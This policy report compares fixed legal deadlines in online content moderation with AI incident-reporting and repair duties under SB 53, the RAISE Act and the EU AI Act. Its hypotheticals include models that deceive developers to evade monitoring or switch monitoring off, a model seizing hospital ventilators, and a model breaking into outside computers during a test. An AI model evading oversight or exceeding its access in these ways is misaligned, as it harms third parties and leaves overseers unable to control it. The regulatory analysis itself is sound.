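The EU's terrorist content regulation pressures platforms to automate but doesn't require it. An authority may declare a platform "exposed to terrorist content" after two removal orders in a year. The platform must then take "specific measures" and report on them within three months. It chooses the measures, which may include automated tools, more moderators or easier ways for users to report content. The measures must be targeted and proportionate and respect users' rights, and automated tools need human oversight. Authorities may not require platforms to monitor everything users post.

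FRA doubts that these limits will work well. Interviewees from several professional groups, including some officials, thought a platform ordered to keep terrorist content off its service would be under strong pressure to use automated tools, even if nobody told it to. Finding new terrorist videos among millions of uploads is difficult without scanning most of the uploads. One expert said, "There's no legal risk for platforms if they over-censor". Some officials disagreed, arguing that platforms make money from users' content and would avoid removing too much of it. Their argument implies that V in the threshold formula is larger than critics assume.

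Most of these interviewees were making predictions, because authorities had made few such declarations. Germany declared the audio platform SoundCloud exposed to terrorist content in 2023 after two orders, and its regulator later found the company's measures appropriate. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, declared TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram exposed in late 2024. Those platforms had received many more orders, from 23 for Instagram to 191 for TikTok. In October 2025 the regulator added Pinterest and WhatsApp's public Channels service (*Further determinations made under Terrorist Content Online Regulation (TCOR)*, 2025). It was still asking the first four services for information about the measures they had taken, so almost a year after the first decisions there was no public basis for judging their effect.

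The threat of a declaration may matter more than the measures themselves. A platform can avoid orders by finding terrorist content before the police do, and FRA warns that this incentive may lead it to remove lawful posts as a precaution. Experts recalled that large platforms stepped up moderation when the regulation was proposed, apparently hoping to make it unnecessary. If they are right, part of the law's effect on automation came before it applied, and comparing the years before and after June 2022 would not capture that part.

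In *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, Albus criticises the EU for giving platforms this responsibility while demanding little information about how they carry it out. Regulators can count removal orders and check whether platforms met the one-hour deadline. They know much less about the far more numerous posts that platforms remove with their own software.

### India's duty to use technical measures

India has gone further and written automation into its rules. The amendments of February 2026 apply to services that could help people create or spread "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic images, video or audio made or altered with a computer. The definition excludes AI-generated text. According to *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, these services must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures including automated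 tools or other suitable mechanisms" against several kinds of unlawful content, including child abuse material, intimate images published without consent, false documents, and depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that does not meet these duties may lose its immunity from liability for what users post. The rules took effect ten days after the government published them, which left little time to test a new classifier.

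The tools suit some of these tasks better than others. Fingerprint matching works well for known images of child abuse, which are unlawful whoever uploads them. A classifier might recognise that someone has altered a politician's speech, but it would also have to distinguish deception from obvious satire. The phrase "other suitable mechanisms" gives platforms some freedom, though a large platform would struggle to check every upload by hand.

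In India, then, automation is partly a legal duty, not only a side effect of the three-hour and two-hour deadlines. The duty and the deadlines can reinforce each other, since a platform that installs filters to satisfy the duty can also use them to meet the deadlines at little extra cost.

### Would platforms have automated anyway?

Large platforms can reasonably reply that they automated mainly because of their size. In the first half of 2025, platforms recorded more than 10 billion moderation decisions in the EU's public database, or about 55 million a day. Most were removals or blocks, and FRA reports that more than half were fully automated. If a person spent 15 seconds on each decision, the platforms would need nearly 29,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day, and many more to find the posts. YouTube has said it employs roughly 10,000 reviewers worldwide.

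Fixed legal deadlines apply to only a tiny part of content removal. EU authorities issued about 3,400 orders in more than three years, according to The Brussels Times, and platforms attribute nearly all their removals to their own rules. YouTube already relied on automated detection two years before the EU's one-hour rule applied. Its software was the first to detect 95% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

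Platforms also automate tasks that have nothing to do with removal deadlines. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to the company's own risk assessment (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The labelled videos could stay online.

Large platforms have classifiers because of their scale, but deadlines can still affect how they use them. A one-hour deadline gives a platform more reason to act without waiting for a reviewer and to set a low cut-off for automatic removal. The German complaint figures suggest that large platforms did little of this under the NetzDG, since they rejected most complaints. A small platform that would not otherwise need automated screening might buy a tool to avoid having someone on duty all night. FRA notes that companies with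 no experience of these tools may find it particularly hard to avoid harming users' rights. Published figures on automation come mainly from the largest companies, which deadlines probably influence least.

### Language models as moderators

Many of these errors come from older classifiers, and language models may do better. FRA's interviewees said that machine-learning tools had improved considerably in recent years but that people still overestimated them. But the interviews ended in January 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. A current language model can read a platform's written rules, the post and the conversation around it, and explain its decision. It should be better than a keyword-based tool at recognising that a post mentioning Hezbollah is a news report.

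It is hard to tell how much better language models are in practice. FRA found that platforms' transparency reports lack the detail needed to detect over-removal, so they are little help in comparing types of software. A model's score on test posts would not settle the question either, unless the test had the same languages and roughly the same share of unlawful posts as the platform.

The base-rate example gives some idea of how much a platform's filter would need to improve. If a language model still caught 95% of unlawful posts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of lawful ones, about 49% of its flags on the million uploads would be right, instead of 9%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, about 90% would be right. A platform could also use a classifier that needs little compute to select the 10,940 most suspicious posts, then have a language model check only those. If the model cleared 90% of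 the lawful posts in that group and confirmed 95% of the unlawful ones, about 1,900 posts would remain, nearly half of them unlawful. Human reviewers could check those in less than 11 hours at 20 seconds each.

Some decisions depend on facts that a platform cannot learn by examining the content, such as whether an accusation of bribery is true or whether the person in an intimate photograph agreed to its publication. The platform needs evidence from the people involved, which takes time to collect.

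For other complaints, accurate language models could make short deadlines much less harmful. A language model could review all 1,000 complaints in the earlier example within minutes, and each review would cost far less than €4, the most it was worth to the platform. But the penalties would stay the same, so the platform would still keep a post up only if the model estimated at least about a 99% chance that it was lawful.

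## Meeting the measure without serving the purpose

If a law requires platforms to answer every complaint within 24 hours, a platform could comply by rejecting each one after a few seconds. That would be compliance theatre, conduct that satisfies the measured requirement of a rule without serving its purpose. It differs from fraud, such as taking three days to answer and reporting one, because the platform did answer in time. It also differs from honest failure, in which a company tries to do what the law intends but does it late or badly. An AI developer could engage in compliance theatre by blocking the one prompt quoted in an incident report and leaving the fault in place.

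Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, so they mostly have to judge it by how its conduct affected the people the law was meant to help.

### Why regulators measure speed

A regulator can check a platform's speed using only the times of the complaint and the decision, but someone has to study the post to check whether the decision was right. Friehe (2020), the head of Germany's Federal Office of Justice, told the Bundestag how much work this took under the NetzDG in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020*. When a user wrote to the office that a platform had mishandled a complaint, the office's lawyers tested the post against every listed offence that might apply, weighed freedom of expression and wrote an opinion. Most of the posts were doubtful cases. If a post was unlawful, the office still had to show that the platform was failing systematically.

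By the end of May 2020, the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings, most of them after messages from users. It had closed 583, nearly all about the handling of complaints, and imposed one fine, for an incomplete report. An incomplete report is much easier to prove than a pattern of wrong decisions.

### Facebook's complaint form

The NetzDG required large platforms to offer a complaint procedure that users could easily recognise and reach directly. Most platforms kept their existing button for reporting breaches of their own rules and added a separate form for complaints under the law. Friehe describes Facebook's form as relatively hidden and hard to use. *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the German government's reply to a parliamentary question, reports that Facebook received only 886 complaints through the form in the first half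 of 2018, concerning 1,704 posts, while YouTube users reported more than 200,000 items.

In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, mainly because Facebook's published report covered only a small part of the complaints it had received about unlawful content. Facebook had counted only those made through the hidden form. The office also found that the report gave inadequate information about how Facebook organised and trained its reviewers and what Facebook told the people involved in a complaint.

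DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reports that Facebook responded by calling the law unclear. This was reasonable, because the law did not settle whether flagging content under a platform's own rules also counted as a complaint about unlawful content, and legal scholars debated this. If it did count, Facebook had left most of its complaints out of the report, but if it didn't, a company could avoid most of its duties under the law by steering users towards its ordinary reporting button.

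Facebook formally objected to the fine, which stopped it from taking effect. The law professor Peukert (2022), in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, describes the case as still pending in October 2021, but Griffin treats the fine as final by September 2021. The fine was small compared with the €50 million maximum.

Complaints through the form rose from 674 in the first half of 2019 to 3,087 in the second half, after the fine. By mid-2021, users could open the form directly from a post but still had to pick a section of the criminal code, according to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparenzbericht Juli 2021* (2021). The fine may have contributed to these changes, but Facebook still received far fewer complaints than its competitors. It received 4,211 in the second half of 2020, compared with 811,469 for Twitter.

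Other platforms' forms had faults too. Friehe reports that every form his office had examined took more than two clicks to reach, and that no route to a form began at the post itself. Some companies made major improvements after the office opened proceedings, without being fined. The problem has continued since the NetzDG ended. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had added unnecessary steps for users reporting illegal content, according to press coverage collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025).

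### Removals under a platform's own rules

Most platforms checked a reported post against German law only if their own rules allowed it. Figures compiled by the German federal government show how YouTube used this legal check over three years. I calculated the share of reported items that YouTube removed.

| Half-year | Items reported | Items removed | Share removed | Removals based on the NetzDG |
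|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2018 | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 250,957 | 54,644 | 21.8% | 23.6% |
| Jan–Jun 2019 | 304,425 | 71,168 | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| Jul–Dec 2019 | 277,478 | 71,907 | 25.9% | 5.2% |
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 388,824 | 90,814 | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Jul–Dec 2020 | 323,792 | 73,477 | 22.7% | 2.5% |

The share of reported items that YouTube removed changed little after 2018, but YouTube came to attribute almost none of those removals to German law. The most likely explanation is that YouTube's own rules came to cover most of what it had previously removed under the law, though the mix of complaints may also have changed. Peukert calls this a "flight into the terms of service" and thinks the NetzDG probably encouraged platforms to tighten their rules.

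All the removals in the table still appeared in YouTube's NetzDG reports, because users had complained through the NetzDG form. When users reported posts with the ordinary button, as they did for nearly all complaints at Facebook, the public could not see how many complaints the platform had received or how quickly it had decided them.

*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined a set of entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found that platforms had labelled 99.8% as breaches of their own rules and 0.2% as illegal content. Entries for illegal content include a field for the legal ground. The online marketplace AliExpress filled in this field with the words "Illegal Content" in 67% of its illegal-content entries, so the field was complete but didn't identify which law the seller had supposedly broken.

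*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details. The researchers also compared the entries with each other and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found so many inconsistencies that they questioned the reliability of the data. Some of the inconsistencies reflected real differences between the services, and platforms may have improved their entries since. But the platforms still supply the data themselves, and Truong and colleagues took their removal delays from this database, so those delays are less certain than they look.

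### The hate speech code

In 2016, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. To check compliance, civil society organisations report posts for about six weeks, first as ordinary users and then, if the platform ignores the report, through channels for trusted organisations.

Many of these organisations doubt that the results reflect what platforms do in the rest of the year. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed them on how accurately the results represented platforms' regular handling of hate speech. The average score was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022. The Commission told companies roughly when a test would take place, and interviewees said that platforms could also recognise one from unusual patterns of reports. One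 interviewee said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew when a test was under way, but did not accept that this changed their behaviour.

Several groups therefore ran their own tests outside the official period. One coalition, sCAN, took part in both official and independent tests and processed the results in the same way. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. A separate test in 2021 also found that companies mostly did worse when the Commission wasn't testing them. The posts and dates differed between rounds, so some of the gap could be chance, but it appeared repeatedly and in the direction the groups had predicted.

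The code was revised in 2025, and the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers a "mystery shopping" test from November to December of that year. A platform passes if it reviews at least half of the notices within 24 hours. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours. The Commission warns that its method has changed too much for comparison with earlier rounds, so the apparent fall in the removal rate since 2022, to 60.6%, may not be real.

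The *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) from INACH, the network of organisations that coordinated the test, gives separate figures for each platform, based on more than 2,000 of the cases.

| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary user's report | No feedback to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 13% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 19% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 5% |
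| X | 55% | 53% | 41% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | 74% |

Instagram has the highest speed score, 82%, and one of the lowest removal rates. That score seems to leave out the notices Instagram never answered, which INACH counted for the other platforms. If they were included, Instagram's score would be about 71%, and TikTok would have the highest.

The score also depends on which notices count. Every tested platform except X considered a significant share of its cases disputed or erroneous, often because the organisation had used the wrong reporting channel. Only 241 of TikTok's 362 notices counted as valid, and its published score was about 90%, compared with 77% in INACH's data. The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours, although YouTube's figure was only 20%. Exclusions like these may partly explain the difference.

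A platform can meet the target without making a single correct decision, because the target covers only the time it takes to review a notice. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises an extreme case that the Slovak organisation digiQ found in its monitoring. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a notice but left up nearly 80% of the content, including incitement to violence. Facebook's median for notices from ordinary users was 41 days.

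Removal rates don't measure accuracy either, since the organisations may be wrong about some of the posts they report. A platform that removed every reported post within an hour would score perfectly on both speed and removal, no matter how many of those posts were lawful.

### Theatre or a sensible process?

Checking house rules first is mostly a sensible way to run a worldwide service, for the reasons of cost and consistency Griffin gives. Peukert points out that the platforms and the German parliament both wanted to stop online debate from becoming more brutal, although the platforms' reasons were commercial. Checking house rules first served the law's aim of removing unlawful posts but did less for its aim of public accountability. Users could lose lawful posts worldwide under rules that no parliament had passed.

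The hidden form is harder to defend. YouTube and Twitter also checked posts against their own rules first, yet they received hundreds of thousands of complaints under NetzDG, so a worldwide process did not require Facebook to make its form hard to find. A Facebook user who pressed the ordinary report button would normally get a decision under Facebook's rules, but not a check under German law. On YouTube, the check under German law led to 16,176 removals in the first half of 2018. In the same period, Facebook removed only 362 posts on any ground after NetzDG complaints. Nobody knows how many illegal posts stayed up because the form was hard to find, or whether Facebook intended this. I still think the form was compliance theatre, because it met the requirement to have a complaint procedure while keeping most users away from it.

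Adding staff during test weeks would also be theatre, because users who reported posts in other months would not benefit, but the evidence that platforms did this is only suggestive. YouTube's poor results look more like ordinary failure, since a company that ignores three-quarters of notices isn't even meeting the measure. TikTok's half-hour decisions could be theatre or ordinary failure. Its software may have been bad at recognising hate speech in Slovak, in which case the company's response to the findings would be better evidence of its intentions than the findings themselves.

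INACH's members also criticise geoblocking, where a platform hides a post only in certain countries. They see it as a way to reduce legal risk while keeping the post available elsewhere. But if a post is illegal in Spain and lawful in Canada, Spanish law can reasonably require only that the platform hide it in Spain, because removing it worldwide would impose one country's speech law on everyone.

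### Better ways to check

Unannounced tests have the most direct evidence behind them, because they repeatedly gave worse results than announced ones. The organisations' latest project, SafeNet, began monitoring continuously in 2023. It used about 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform and found that most companies fell well short of the code's commitments. Spreading reports over the whole year makes a test harder to spot and prevents companies from adding staff only for the test period. The tests should also include lawful posts that a hurried moderator might mistake for illegal ones. Testers would have to write these posts themselves, as Bits of Freedom did with its Dutch web pages, because a false report about a stranger's post could get it removed.

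Auditors could also draw a random sample of complaints from a platform's records and give the posts to lawyers who do not know what the platform decided. They would then compare the lawyers' answers with the platform's, separately for posts it removed and posts it left up. A legal evaluation for the German justice ministry concluded that the claim of systematic over-removal under the NetzDG would remain "mere speculation" without a thorough review of content, which this kind of audit would supply.

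Auditing a sample of removals need not be very expensive. YouTube removed 73,477 items after NetzDG complaints in the second half of 2020. If 10% of them were lawful, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%. At two hours per item, reviewing the sample would take one lawyer 800 hours, or about five months. The sample would have to include items removed under the platform's own rules, or it would miss 97.5% of the removals. Platforms would also have to keep removed posts long enough for auditors to see them. The NetzDG required platforms to keep them for ten weeks.

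The EU already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. KPMG, a consultancy, reports that in the latest round auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, especially on the handling of users' appeals. An auditor can find a faulty procedure without learning how many posts the platform misjudged, and blind samples would help estimate that number.

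Successful appeals are easier to count, and they can reveal a sudden drop in quality, as they did at YouTube in 2020. Outside dispute bodies provide similar figures. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned TikTok's decisions to leave up potential hate speech in 83% of the cases it decided, according to Euronews (2026). The figure was 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Like YouTube's appeal figures, these cover only disputed decisions, so they don't measure the error rate across all decisions. Platforms also may not act when a user wins. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that in disputes brought by civil society groups, the centre knew of only "a handful" of cases in which platforms had acted on its rulings. A regulator should therefore count the posts that platforms actually remove or restore after an appeal.

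A platform could keep that number low by making its appeal form as hard to find as Facebook's complaint form was. Blind sampling would help because it would include wrong decisions that nobody had appealed.

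## The deadlines in AI law and in current proposals

Nearly all fixed deadlines in AI law are for reporting incidents to an authority. When legislators require a company to repair, restrict or withdraw a model, they usually write "immediately" or let an official set the deadline. An AI company has to judge for itself whether the duty applies, as a platform does under a law triggered by complaints. But often nobody has complained to the AI company, so the time allowed starts to run only when the company discovers a problem.

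### Four sets of reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for people who work at AI companies, summarises SB 53 and the code of practice. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* goes through the two state laws clause by clause.

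| Element | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, Article 73 | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to believe so | Provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident | Developer becomes aware of a serious incident involving its model |
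| Length | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Required action | Report to the Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, to an appropriate authority | Report to the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour cases, to an appropriate authority | Report to a national authority or the EU's AI Office, then investigate and correct | Report to the AI Office, then send updates and a final report |
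| Standard of judgement | Discovery | Reasonable belief | Causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Serious harm of a listed type |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | National penalties; AI Office fines for systems it supervises | Fines for breaching the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Remedy for mistakes | Attorney general must sue to obtain a penalty | Attorney general must sue to obtain a penalty | Company may complete an incomplete first report later | Later reports can correct the first |

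Both state laws apply only to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later modifications. The European threshold for the most capable models is a tenth of that. The amount of computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half as many operations, neither state law would require the developer to report incidents involving it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, but the RAISE Act has no such clause.

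The state penalties are small compared with those in the content laws. A developer counts as "large" in California if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that amount. The EU's terrorist content regulation allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for persistent failure, which would be $20 million on the same revenue. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

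New York's legislature originally wanted much higher penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the governor signed the RAISE Act, reports that the version then on her desk set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Her amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

### What counts as discovery

The gap between 72 hours and 15 days can be larger than it looks, because the two periods may start at different times. Suppose engineers notice odd entries in a model's activity records on 1 March 2027. By 3 March they have good reason to believe the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. They confirm it on 20 March.

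In New York, the developer must report by 6 March, 72 hours after it had grounds for a reasonable belief. In California, the deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident. If it discovered the incident on 3 March, the report is due on 18 March. If discovery requires confirmation, the report is due on 4 April, more than four weeks after New York's deadline. A company that operates in both states would probably report to both at once, so New York's deadline may also determine when California receives its report.

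The 24-hour deadline is narrower than it first appears. Under the Californian wording that Kodama and Chen quote, it covers only "a critical safety incident" that could soon kill or badly injure someone. The event must therefore already be a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
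- harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury

All three require that harm has already happened. Gluck's comparison also includes loss of property in the third, and the Future of Privacy Forum mentions major property damage.

A fourth kind of incident, which Davis Wright Tremaine leaves out, does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The model described at the start of this report, which switched off its monitoring software, could qualify if it had also deceived its developer.

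Suppose instead that a model openly takes control of a hospital's ventilators because of a badly written instruction, and staff notice before anyone is hurt. The danger is imminent, but on a literal reading of the law, neither the 24-hour deadline nor the 15-day one would have started, because the model has injured and deceived no one. A sensible company would call the hospital at once, but the law, which seems to have been written for such emergencies, would not require it to report to an authority.

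### Europe's code of practice

The code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Disruptions and breaches probably have the shortest deadlines because a power failure or a breach may still be spreading, and an early warning can help others. It may also take longer to establish whether a model had anything to do with a death.

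After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. Reporting in stages spares engineers from having to explain a fault before they understand it. But the code sets no limit on how long the developer may take to resolve the incident. Having to keep sending updates would put mild pressure on a slow company.

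OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter of the code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The act gives no number of days for these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Only the code sets precise deadlines, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A signatory that reported a breach on the sixth day would not automatically have broken the act, though it would have trouble explaining why six days was not undue delay. A company that had not signed could dispute what "undue delay" means from the start.

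### When Article 73 starts to matter

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed large parts of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the rules on which systems are high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as in force since August 2026.

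The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems therefore takes effect before the rules that make a system high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report anything under Article 73 until those rules apply.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the reporting duty for years, while a competitor's identical tool launched in January 2028 would be covered. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

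Once it takes effect, Article 73 will give companies more leeway than its deadlines suggest. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the official text, says a company must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If it does not have all the facts in time, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

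Article 73 also bars engineers from investigating an incident by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless they first tell the authorities. This protects evidence, as does the requirement in the content laws that platforms keep copies of removed posts. It could also slow a repair, because engineers often find a fault by changing one part at a time. Cutting off customers' access should not conflict with the rule if the system itself is left unchanged. A company that wants to experiment quickly has a good reason to contact the authorities early.

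### A break-in that harms no one

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in what it believes is a closed environment, but a setup mistake has left the environment connected to the internet. The model enters an unrelated company's computer system. It doesn't copy or damage anything, and the developer finds out the next day. Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

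Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report this. The first category covers access to the model's own weights, but here the model gained access to somebody else's computers. There was no catastrophic harm. The developer arguably lost control of the model, but nobody was hurt and no property was lost. The fourth category would apply only if the model had deceived its developer to evade controls or monitoring, and this model pursued its task openly. If it had hidden the break-in from its monitors, the developer would have to consider whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen note that deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

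A harmless break-in does not have to be reported in New York either, because the RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same way. The Act's shorter deadline and "reasonable belief" standard affect how soon a developer must report and how sure it has to be of the facts.

In most cases, Article 73 would not cover it either. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the outside company's system held personal data, a lawyer might argue that the model's entry breached data protection law and therefore fundamental rights. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems on the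 EU market, and a general model undergoing a hacking test is unlikely to be one.

The code of practice comes closest, since it requires a "serious cybersecurity breach" to be reported within five days. The unauthorised entry was certainly a breach, but it is debatable whether it was serious. Nothing was lost, which could count against calling it serious, but a model had broken into a real company without anyone intending it.

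| Rule | Would the developer have to report the break-in? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Very unlikely |
| Code of practice | Possibly, within five days |

California's Office of Emergency Services might still learn of the incident from the developer's risk summaries. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The break-in might appear in a summary if the developer treated it as relevant to such an assessment, but that could be months later, and the developer would decide how much to include.

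For events like this one, the wording of the definition matters far more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. A legislator who wants to learn about near misses would achieve more by adding unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition's list than by shortening the deadline.

### Duties to correct, restrict or withdraw

The EU's AI Act contains most of the existing duties to act. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty depends on non-compliance, so a system that met every requirement could cause an accident without triggering it. Article 20 was postponed and applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

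"Immediately" in Article 20 may be the shortest deadline in the act or one of the longest, depending on how a court reads it. A company can disable a system within minutes, but a proper repair might take weeks. The article lets the company choose between them "as appropriate", so it could start a repair at once and leave the system running during the repair. An official would then have to show that disabling the system was the only appropriate choice.

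Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the act must "without undue delay" (as reproduced by Springlex) order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days. This is the act's clearest fixed deadline for repairing or withdrawing an AI system. The period starts only after an official has evaluated the system and issued the order. Three weeks is also far longer than any of the limits for obeying an order to remove online content.

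An authority can also set a deadline for changes to a system that complies with the act but is still dangerous, according to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*. *Article 83* covers formal faults, such as a missing safety mark or incomplete technical documents. If the company does not fix them, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn "without delay".

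For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 93 of the act allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. Article 93 sets no deadline for the evaluation, the request or the developer's response, so the act sets no fixed time for repairing or withdrawing the models that worry legislators most.

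The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, similar powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. If the office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a "reasonable period" stated in the decision, but it must first send the company its preliminary findings. If the company ignores the order, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day, so a company that delayed would soon owe far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

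| Provision | Required action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Company corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a non-compliant high-risk system | "Immediately" |
| Article 73 | Company investigates and corrects after reporting an incident | "Without delay" |
| Article 73 | Authority takes appropriate measures after receiving a report | 7 days |
| Article 75c | Company obeys an AI Office decision | "Reasonable period" set in the decision |
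| Article 79 | Company obeys an authority's order to correct, withdraw or recall | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
| Article 82 | Company removes the danger from a compliant system | Set by the authority |
| Article 83 | Authority restricts a system or has it withdrawn over formal faults | "Without delay" |
| Article 93 | Developer of a general-purpose model reduces a risk, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | None |
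| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developer follows its own published plan for responding to incidents | Whatever the plan promises |

The seven-day limit in the table applies to the authority. The EU's terrorist content rules set no deadline for an authority to issue a removal order, but they give the platform one hour to comply. Article 73 at least requires officials to respond to a company's report within a week, with measures that can include withdrawal and recall. They would probably struggle to judge a complicated fault in that time, particularly if the company's first report was incomplete, and may often settle for a temporary restriction or a request for more information.

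Other official deadlines are longer. If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the act, the authority can ask the office to step in. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the company has observed or others have reported, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so. Even if its model can produce thousands of these images, the company only has to show that its corrective measures are reasonable and adequate. An American platform, by contrast, has 48 hours to remove a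 single such image after a valid request. The difference makes some sense, because deleting an image is much simpler than stopping a model from making new ones.

### Self-imposed deadlines in the United States

Neither state law directly requires a developer to repair or withdraw a model after an incident. SB 53's predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went further by including a shutdown requirement. Critics said the requirement was technically infeasible and would hamper open-source development, in which anyone can download and run a model. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended act has no such ban.

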